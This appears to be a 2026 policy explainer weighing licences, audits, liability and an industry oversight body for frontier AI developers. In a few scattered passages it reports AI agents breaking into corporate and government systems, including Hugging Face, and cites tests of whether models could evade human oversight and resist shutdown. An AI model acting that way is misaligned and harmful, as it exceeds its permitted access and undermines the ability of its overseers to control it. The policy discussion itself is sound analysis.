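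Under the last principle, authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without safeguards to match. As reported, the principle could describe a licence with a hold point at each level, where the developer must show that it meets the standard before going on. It could also describe a stop order, where the developer may continue until an official finds a shortfall.

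Amodei would make federal law a minimum and let states be stricter in many areas. He would also keep existing civil liability, so a developer that followed the safety rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Anthropic's October draft, by contrast, would have overridden certain state AI laws. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research group, pointed to the gap between the two documents in remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but observed that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He suggested that someone turn Amodei's essay into a strong federal bill and see whether the company backed it.

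Amodei has promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. But his essay does not commit Anthropic to any particular threshold, deadline or penalty, and those details determine how much a law would constrain the company.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred arrangements that companies can join or leave. In June the president signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, although it includes measures on national security.

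On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

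Some of the accord's contents overlap with the audit bills, but unlike the bills, the accord does not make it illegal for a company to ignore its auditor, and it does not require audits of developers that never signed. It may still make legislation a little easier to pass, because companies that have already hired auditors and set up committees will find it harder to argue that the same duties would be unworkable in a statute.

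### The outlook in Congress

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that the party's leaders had joined calls for a bill on AI risks and could pass one even if the White House responded coolly. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original House sponsor of the Sanders-Casar bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the agenda "on day 1". But her party has not united behind that bill, and Wilkins thought it was unclear whether more moderate Democrats would support it.

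The new majorities take over in January 2027, when all the pending bills expire. The change matters most in the Senate Commerce Committee, which received both S. 2938 and the Sanders bill under Cruz's chairmanship. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. She has proposed her own AI framework and could give licensing bills the hearings and votes they have not had.

Getting a licensing bill through the full Senate is harder. Under its present rules, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would almost certainly need Republican help. Hawley's long interest in the subject suggests they could find some, but he has recently sponsored a testing programme rather than a licence.

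A licensing bill would then go to Trump, who would probably veto it. He has issued an executive order against mandatory licensing. He also told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence" and that he would not rein it in, but this is weaker evidence, because he had just told his officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and seemed not to know that the word had a narrower meaning. Overriding a veto would require two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators with full attendance.

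A federal licence for frontier developers is therefore unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless another incident changes his mind or the minds of many Republicans. An audit law is more likely to pass. The FRONTIER Act has a Republican sponsor, the six companies have accepted outside auditors in principle, and Trump, who signed the accord, could present such a law as its continuation. Sponsors could also attach a narrow measure, such as mandatory incident reports, to a spending or defence bill that he would be reluctant to veto.

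## The case for licensing frontier developers

Supporters of licensing generally accept that audits and stop orders would do some good, but object that both let the developer act first. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed version of this case two months after Altman's first Senate hearing. Its 24 contributors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper discussed a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one.

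### Harm that nobody can undo

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, no government can recover every copy. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. The best models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

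A developer may also not know everything its model can do when it releases it. Some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, although researchers dispute how sudden the jumps were. Users discovered others after release, such as solving harder problems when told to reason step by step. Nobody can test every task in advance. If outsiders find a dangerous ability after the weights are public, an order against the developer will achieve little.

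The argument is weaker for models that stay on their developers' servers, because the developer can filter requests, monitor users and withdraw the model, though withdrawal can't undo harm already done. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of how AI might enable a major terrorist attack, says he expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks the developer of a closed model can make misuse very hard if it uses all the available tools.

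Supporters also want developers to need permission before training a model, because thieves can steal it before release and because testing and internal use expose it to the world before launch. Anderljung and colleagues point to two American precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate even for test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass security checks and accept inspections. In both cases the government regulates research because the research itself can hurt outsiders.

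In 2023, the worry that a model could be dangerous before release was largely about later models. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call for licensing nine days after he testified. It cited outside tests that had found GPT-4 and Claude incapable of evading human oversight and becoming hard to shut down. In 2026, according to the Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by four leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into hundreds of American and Australian corporate and government systems. None of the breaches caused a catastrophe, but they make it hard to argue that the danger begins only at release.

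### The burden of proof

Developers have their own training records, test results and records of what went wrong, while everyone else has mostly what developers choose to publish. Brundage et al. (2026) found that outsiders still lacked reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate. The Trump administration's voluntary reviews have done little to help the public. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the standards are confidential and that neither the government nor the companies must publish the results or say who took part (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

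Audits and disclosure could narrow that gap without a licence. A licence adds a rule for cases in which the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators cannot tell whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If officials need proof of danger to block the release, they must let it go ahead. Under a licence, the developer must keep testing, add safeguards or abandon the release.

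Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain how a regulator's power to withhold approval changes a company's behaviour. The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests. Those tests account for most of the cost of regulation, and the agency's decision for much less. A drug company also earns more from its new products than its old ones, and will need the same agency's approval for the next one. It therefore has good reason to keep the regulator's trust, even when cheating on one application would be profitable. Frontier developers depend on new models in much the same way.

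Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* compares frontier AI to the trade in patent medicines before modern drug law. A 1906 federal act imposed labelling rules but let sellers market their products without prior approval. Ten years later, government chemists tested Clark Stanley's snake-oil liniment and found it was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine.

But developers may not fully know what their models can do either. Microsoft admitted that, despite rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only through controlled releases to users. A duty to prove safety would make developers investigate more thoroughly. If some evidence comes only from real use, however, the agency would have to license limited releases before general ones, much as the FDA allows small human trials before a drug goes on sale.

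### Slowing down together

A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Both companies might prefer that everyone take the three months, but neither wants to go first. If every licence required the same tests, neither company would have to act before the other.

People inside the industry have made much the same argument. According to CBS News, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued after the November elections that the race must slow while models are near human level. Developers would then have time to examine how their models behave, check the work the models do for them and improve alignment, the effort to make a model pursue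 its developers' intended goals. He describes the companies as "begging" for that time, and thinks that without it, someone will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and able to hide it.

The evidence on whether companies will keep their own safety promises is mixed. Anthropic said in 2023, and Meta and OpenAI in 2025, that they would stop or delay work if a model's capabilities exceeded what their safeguards could handle. On 3 September 2026, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep its word. Later that month, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. A leading company can evidently pause voluntarily, but it also decides when to resume, and its rivals do not have to pause with it.

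Competition is a clearer argument for a rule that binds every developer than for case-by-case permission. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay every frontier company even if no official judged their models. An American licence would also leave foreign rivals free to continue. Microsoft wanted licensing to be a basis for cooperation between countries, partly because model weights are easy to move across borders. Sanders and Casar would make an international ban on superintelligence a goal of American policy.

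### Trust and the older industries

Microsoft's blueprint describes how Elisha Otis cut the cable of his own lift before a crowd in New York in 1854. His new safety brake stopped the lift from falling, and people who had thought lifts too dangerous began to accept them. The blueprint also cites the circuit breakers that city codes require and the emergency brakes on school buses. But Otis won public acceptance without a licence, so his story is a better argument for safety devices than for prior approval.

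*Certified Safe* describes approval regulation as a success at the FDA and the FAA. Patients and passengers cannot check a pill or an aircraft themselves, so they rely on an agency that had the power to refuse it. AI companies could benefit from similar trust. Wiblin cites polls in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and four in five wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 document, borrows its hazard categories from nuclear facilities. These categories let a regulator reserve its strictest rules for the systems that could do the most damage.

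This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about irreversible harm. Aviation became safe over decades, partly because engineers and regulators studied crashes. A columnist wrote in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that if the worst fears about AI are right, it is the first technology that people cannot risk learning about through disasters. Supporters can reply that AI should therefore start with stricter rules than aviation did. But the regulator would have to judge models with far less experience of them than the FAA has of aircraft.

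Carpenter and Ezell identify six conditions that made approval workable for medicines. Frontier AI meets them only in part. They do not advocate licensing, and they take no position on whether the benefits of FDA approval outweigh its drawbacks.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A particular molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
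| Identifiable companies | Sponsors that file applications and hold patents | A few well-known developers, but many firms that adapt or deploy their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Testing that the regulator can see | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Mostly internal tests, with inconsistent records |
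| Development that the regulator can see | Drugs are hard to sell unnoticed, because insurers and doctors are involved | Huge training runs are hard to hide, but smaller or foreign ones may escape notice |
| An industry and institutions that help | A manageable number of firms, plus professional standards for doctors | Few leading firms for now, and young professional standards |

Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for effective approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, though they could develop. The 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act gave federal officials no veto over new drugs, and review before sale began only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and a series of crises. A government might likewise begin with registration and incident reports and learn from them. But Carpenter and Ezell also see danger in waiting, because a severe enough disaster could be hard to recover from,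 and the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start.

Some supporters of licensing are nearly as cautious. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing might be excessive for the models of the time, and wanted governments to invest first in safety standards, better tests and expert staff. *Certified Safe* likewise recommends several steps for governments to take before they apply approval regulation to frontier models.

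### The company, the training run or a halt

Anderljung and colleagues note that a government could license either the company or the activity. An agency that licensed companies would not have to predict what an untrained model will be able to do, and executives would risk losing the whole business if the agency revoked their licence. But a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. OpenAI, for example, might well have held a company licence in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

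Licensing each large training run addresses the fear of theft or escape more directly, and lets an agency hold rivals to the same tests at the same stage. Microsoft proposed licences for training and deployment, with advance notice of large runs, risk assessments, tests by insiders and outside experts, and several checkpoints along the way. It also proposed licensing data centres, whose operators could check that a customer had the right licence and report unusually heavy computing that looked like a large training run. Microsoft had a stake in the design, since it had built the data centre where OpenAI trained its GPT models, although it said developers should be able to qualify to run their own.

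Sanders and Casar would halt advanced development until the licensing agency exists. Without a halt, developers would keep training models between the law's passage and the agency's first decision, while Congress provides money and the agency hires experts and writes rules. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, allows 360 days just to produce a plan for permanent oversight. Wiblin points to growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If they do, the agency might start work after someone has already built the models it was meant to stop.

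A halt until the rules take effect would also give developers an interest in getting a competent agency running quickly. If they can keep working in the meantime, a company that dislikes the rules gains from every month it delays them through lobbying and litigation.

Sanders, one of the sponsors, argues that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control. An ordinary licence assumes that some set of conditions would make the activity acceptably safe, but Anderljung and colleagues called the reliable control of powerful models a largely unsolved problem. An agency that opened before anyone had solved it would have no good test to apply, and might end up approving applicants because their paperwork was in order. The sponsors would ban superintelligence permanently rather than license it.

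A halt stops every covered model, even those that a competent agency would have approved quickly. But it may be easier to explain to voters than a licensing scheme. Wiblin expects that after another shocking incident, the best-informed groups will rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence".

### The facts in dispute

A licence prevents harm only when the agency stops a dangerous model that the developer, auditors and courts would otherwise have let through. Let p be the chance that a given model is dangerous in this way, q the chance that the agency catches it, H the harm it would do, and C the cost of the review, including the benefits people lose while they wait for safe models. Licensing is then worthwhile if:

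p × q × H > C

Supporters of licensing rely heavily on the scale of the possible harm. If a model could kill millions of people, even a small chance of that happening might justify a long wait before release. But if the agency is very unlikely to identify dangerous models, licensing would delay releases and prevent almost none of the harm, however severe it might be.

The case for licensing depends on AI being able to cause harm so large and fast that acting afterwards would be too late. The breaches of 2026 are good evidence that AI can cause harm quickly, but much weaker evidence that the harm could be that large. To license a training run, the agency also has to know about it. The size of frontier data centres makes runs easier to detect, though Carpenter and Ezell warn that more efficient methods could let smaller organisations build frontier models.

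The agency's tests must then pick out dangerous models. The Semafor columnist doubts that a model can truly be certified as safe. Even without that ability, a regulator could do some good if its tests caught a fair share of the dangerous models and the developers of the other dangerous models did not simply learn to pass the tests.

Supporters need to show, from the record of reactors, medicines and aircraft, that prior approval made products safer without crippling the industry. They also need an agency that can decide quickly. Florian Douetteau, who runs the software company Dataiku, welcomed Altman's idea but said the hard part would be making the licensing process keep up with innovation (AIwire, *Altman’s Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response*, 2023). The licensed companies must also stay far enough ahead that no unlicensed or foreign developer builds the same model while they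 wait for approval.

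## The case against licensing frontier developers

Many opponents of licensing doubt that an agency could decide quickly or identify the dangerous models. Some would reject licensing even if it could. The most powerful of them is President Trump, whose June order disclaims mandatory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). That clause limits what officials can do under the order but does not bind Congress. Some of those officials had publicly compared an earlier version of the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

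In September, Trump said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports the word as "robust" rather than "globalist". The difference matters because an American licence could be robust without being globalist. In both versions he also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which leaves little room for a licence.

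Economists, computer scientists and think tanks have made the case in more detail. Some of their arguments apply to any licensing scheme, and others only to a badly designed one.

### Incumbents and the rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can do things for companies that companies cannot do themselves, such as keeping out new competitors. Established firms are few and each has a lot to gain, so they organise and lobby, while their customers each lose a little and mostly don't notice. Some of Stigler's evidence came from state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, which tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete.

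A licence directly controls who can enter the market. According to AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, this is why economists were less surprised than most people when Altman asked the Senate for one. A few weeks before he testified, a leaked Google memo had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection from competitors. The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* pointed out that a licence would create one.

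Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. LeCun had an interest of his own, since strict licensing could have stopped Meta from giving its models away. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) described lobbying for licensing as itself a form of capture. They expected licensed companies to gain power in policy debates and to dismiss critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

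The evidence about OpenAI's motives is mixed. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had privately lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, which suggests that it wanted to choose its own rules. But Altman had asked the Senate to spare smaller firms, and by 2025 he opposed government approval before release, even though OpenAI was by then a much larger incumbent with more to gain from barriers to competition. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and Stigler's theory applies to an agency whatever the motives of the people who asked for it.

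Evidence from older industries gives the theory some support. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations, and a study that found makers of novel medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established firms. But they also cite studies in which the quality of care improved after states began licensing health occupations, so a licence that benefits an industry may also benefit its customers.

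Congress could exempt small firms. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have licensed only "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues object that OpenAI was fairly obscure before ChatGPT, so such a rule could miss a newcomer with a dangerous model. A compute threshold works better, because a developer that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for an application too. The design of the licensing rules can therefore address the cost of applying. Stigler's broader point still counts against any licence, because companies have an incentive to capture the power to exclude competitors, whoever holds it, and conflict-of-interest rules can make capture harder without removing that incentive.

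### A model with no single use

Regulators find it easiest to approve a product when they can test it as people will use it. Crash tests, for example, simulate common collisions. A frontier model is harder to test this way because people may use it to write software, advise patients or do something its developer never considered. Guha and colleagues ask how a regulator can set standards for a "taskless" technology. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but it judged each one as a medical product.

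Updates have caused trouble even for medical devices. The FDA has begun to explore plans under which a device's first approval also covers limited later changes, but not changes such as using it on a new group of patients. A developer that improves a general-purpose model every few weeks would need to know which improvements required a new licence.

Opponents also fear that such a regulator could reach too far. The libertarian magazine Reason (2023) warned that it could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy. The Trump administration would rather have existing agencies regulate each use of AI. According to the news site Forkast, in September 2026 all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators just for AI.

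But a licensing agency could test models for a few severe dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves, which Altman mentioned in 2023, without judging every use. Trump's own order takes a similar approach, telling the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Agencies that regulate banks or hospitals would also have had little reason to examine the model that broke into Hugging Face in July, because it was still in testing. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for mandatory vetting partly because dangerous cyber capabilities are no longer theoretical.

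Even if a licensing agency considered only a short list of dangers, it would have to judge how much a model adds to what a determined person could already find. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. Their comparison is little evidence about the models of 2026, but an agency would still have to make the same kind of comparison for those models.

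A frontier model has no single use, which is a reason to doubt any agency that promises to certify such a model as safe in general. A licence could still cover a few named dangers if the agency has tests that can detect them.

### Visible harms and invisible delays

Licensing officials would face more blame for approving a harmful model than for delaying a useful one. If they approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital, reporters would find the victims and Congress would summon the officials. If they delayed a model that would have sped up the search for a cure, the patients who died in the meantime would never know that an earlier approval might have saved them. Economists have long argued that the same imbalance makes the FDA too cautious.

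The effect on decisions can be large. As before, let p be the chance that a model is dangerous and H the harm it would do. Let B be the benefit of releasing it now rather than after further review. An official who counted everyone's gains and losses equally would approve it if:

p × H < B

An official who takes all the blame for the harm, but gets credit for only a share s of the benefit, would approve it only if:

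p × H < s × B

An official who gives the benefits of release one tenth as much weight as the harms will hold back a model even when the benefit of immediate release is nine times the expected harm.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a medicine, because the model might help the whole economy. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* predicts that officials would refuse to approve life-saving services on a hunch, or block AI that gives professional advice for fear of upsetting occupational licensing boards.

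Opponents also think that people exaggerate the harms of new technology. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 some people feared synthetic biology would soon let amateurs engineer deadly viruses in their garages. The predicted disasters did not happen. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, bases a general policy of "permissionless innovation" on this sort of reasoning. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and use targeted laws against specific abuses. In a passage quoted in the institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI*, he notes that America had no federal internet agency during the digital revolution.

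Supporters of licensing can invoke Thierer's exception by citing the breaches of 2026 as evidence that cyberattacks by AI agents are a concrete and near-term threat. The internet is also a limited precedent, since early websites could not break into other companies' computers on their own.

A more general reply is that developers err in the opposite direction, towards releasing too early. Without an agency, the decision stays with the developer, which earns the revenue from an early release while strangers bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. An overcautious agency may well do more damage than an overconfident company if the worst outcome is a few months of bad medical advice, but some bias towards refusal is worth having if the worst outcome is a pandemic.

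Congress could also reduce the bias by setting a deadline after which an application succeeds automatically, as with the FDA's 30-day wait for human drug trials, though an understaffed agency would then let models through unexamined. The bias affects any agency with the power to refuse, so this objection counts against every licence to some degree, but much less against one with firm deadlines and narrow grounds for refusal.

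### Rivals outside the law

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized the Sanders-Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, said that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, and that the bill would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. He also said the benefits of AI were already tangible, while many of the most dire risks were speculative.

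Kapoor and Narayanan worried that some developers, at home or abroad, would ignore a licensing law. In 2023 they estimated that someone could train Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, for less than $1 million. Its developer, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, had used 384 chips for 60 days. They noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. If language models followed the same path, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to about $23 million in seven years. Many more groups could then afford one, and Kapoor and Narayanan thought that policing them would require draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They concluded that licensing would delay unlicensed development by a few years at most.

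Opponents also argued that licensing would concentrate the industry among a few companies. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce it, because an unenforceable licence would not keep competitors out. The two claims could both be true if law-abiding American startups gave up while criminals and foreign companies carried on. That would leave everyone worse off except the incumbents and the people breaking the law.

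The objection from cheap models is weaker against a law with a high threshold. Falcon had 40 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, so by the rule of thumb its training took about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly one fortieth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Supporters can also accept that licensing would help for only a few years, because they want that time to improve safeguards before dangerous capabilities become cheap.

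Licensing would be harder to apply to developers in China. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points to the bill's goal of international agreements, but the Chinese government would have to agree to them and then comply. Congress could require foreign developers to get a licence before selling in the United States, as foreign drug companies must. That would not stop them from training models at home, and it would do little to control weights that anyone can download.

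Chinese developers, however, also face prior approval. According to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, China's algorithm registry began as a light requirement that applied after deployment, but regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and its agreement with "core socialist values". This may do little to slow training, but it weakens the claim that only American companies would have to wait for officials. A licence could even protect an American lead if it required better security against theft of model weights.

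Castro argued against a pause and a ban. His argument applies to an ordinary licence only if the review significantly reduces American developers' lead. A review that ran alongside their own testing might reduce it very little.

### Open models and free speech

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets outsiders study, modify and test it without asking permission. Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws in software, and that licensing could make it harder for users to expose a model's harms. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024) credits open-source work with most of the progress in AI safety. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a monoculture in which thousands of applications rely on one company's model and share its weaknesses. Every employer might reject the same job applicant because they all use the same tool.

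Most open models would fall below a high threshold and would need no licence. Outsiders would learn most from the weights of the largest models, but releasing those weights could also do the most harm. However the law is drafted, it must either cover these releases and stop some useful ones, or exempt them even though nobody can undo a release.

Some opponents worry more that politicians would abuse licensing. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, predicted that an FDA-style agency for AI would probably punish companies the government disliked, and thought the risk especially high for a product that can create expressive content. An official who controls a company's revenue could demand changes to what its model says about the president.

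The government can already pressure AI companies without a licensing law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. A licensing statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would give companies more protection than they had in those talks, though a hostile administration could still abuse the statute.

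The First Amendment might limit the statute too. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require the government's permission before someone may speak. In *Bernstein v. United States* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent. Model weights also differ from source code, because programmers read code to exchange ideas but nobody can read billions of weights that way.

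*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment may protect models or their outputs to some degree but does not rule out licensing. It also warns that due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a licensing board to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to ban a film, and to bear the burden of proof there. If judges applied the same rule to the publication of weights, developers would no longer have to prove their models safe, which is much of what supporters want from a licence. A licence to train would probably be easier to defend in court, because it would regulate the use of computers before there was anything to publish.

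## The case for audits, court orders and liability instead of licences

Many people who reject licensing accept that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model. They would let developers train and release models without asking first, but give them enforceable safety duties and have a judge or senior official step in when something goes badly wrong. These duties would be stricter than the White House accord. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Blumenthal told a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" by the accord. Advocates of this middle position disagree about who should write the rules, who should check them, and how much to leave to lawsuits.

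### Rules for the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies, regardless of which models they build. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

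They think definitions based on models go out of date too quickly. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed a bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also do better when they have longer to think, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation. Regulators would also face awkward choices, such as whether to count a failed run that restarts from a saved copy. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

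Ball and Ramakrishnan also disagree with the comparison between AI and medicines. They think a frontier developer is more like a bank, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. A frontier developer, however, might let a foreign spy steal a secret training method without breaking any rule about its models. It might also create a serious risk by using a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge alongside a weaker model that has a lot of it. An agency that approved each model separately could miss that risk.

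Under their approach, a developer could have to report regularly on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using. It would also report big decisions between those regular reports. Nobody would have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

None of this rules out a licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on how strict the duties should be, and their options range from disclosure to oversight like that of nuclear plants, including operating licences. Their argument supports the middle position mainly by showing how a regulator could supervise development without approving each model.

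A developer might try to escape the law by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and bankruptcy law already have ways to deal with this, and that with so few firms the trick would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that much smaller developers will build dangerous models.

### Auditors and their clients

Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, private auditors licensed or registered by the government would check that companies follow the rules. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would begin with government examiners because no healthy market in AI auditing exists yet. ARI expects the government to need private help eventually because of the volume of work.

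Under ARI's proposal, private auditors could take over, in stages, the job of checking whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, but the government would always judge whether the plan meets federal minimum standards. An auditor who can only check whether a company followed its plan may have to give a clean report to a company whose plan is bad. ARI complained in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (August 2026) that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

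Auditors also have a reason to go easy on the companies that pay them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* raises this objection to Anthropic's draft, under which AI companies could end up paying the evaluators' salaries. In ARI's scheme, the fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Once the market matured, each developer would have two auditors for each type of risk, one it chose and one the government assigned. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review.

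### An industry body with a government supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a similar body for frontier AI in July 2026, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering its own version.

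Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, gives the most detailed plan. He thinks an industry body could write rules faster and with more expertise than a federal agency, partly because it could pay for good engineers. He estimates that they cost about $1 million a year each, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He also thinks the body would be more independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit.

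Every frontier developer would have to obey the body's rules. Most of its governors would come from outside the industry, as at FINRA, whose board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A government supervisor would approve each rule. If the body failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could impose its own, and Thomas expects this threat to keep the body working. A charge on providers of computing power would fund the body, so that no single developer could cut off its funding.

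This plan is very close to a licence in one respect, because Thomas would require every model to pass safety tests before deployment, including models that only the developer's own staff use. Google's version would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of deployment in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Thomas would let developers train models without prior permission, though auditors would examine the training.

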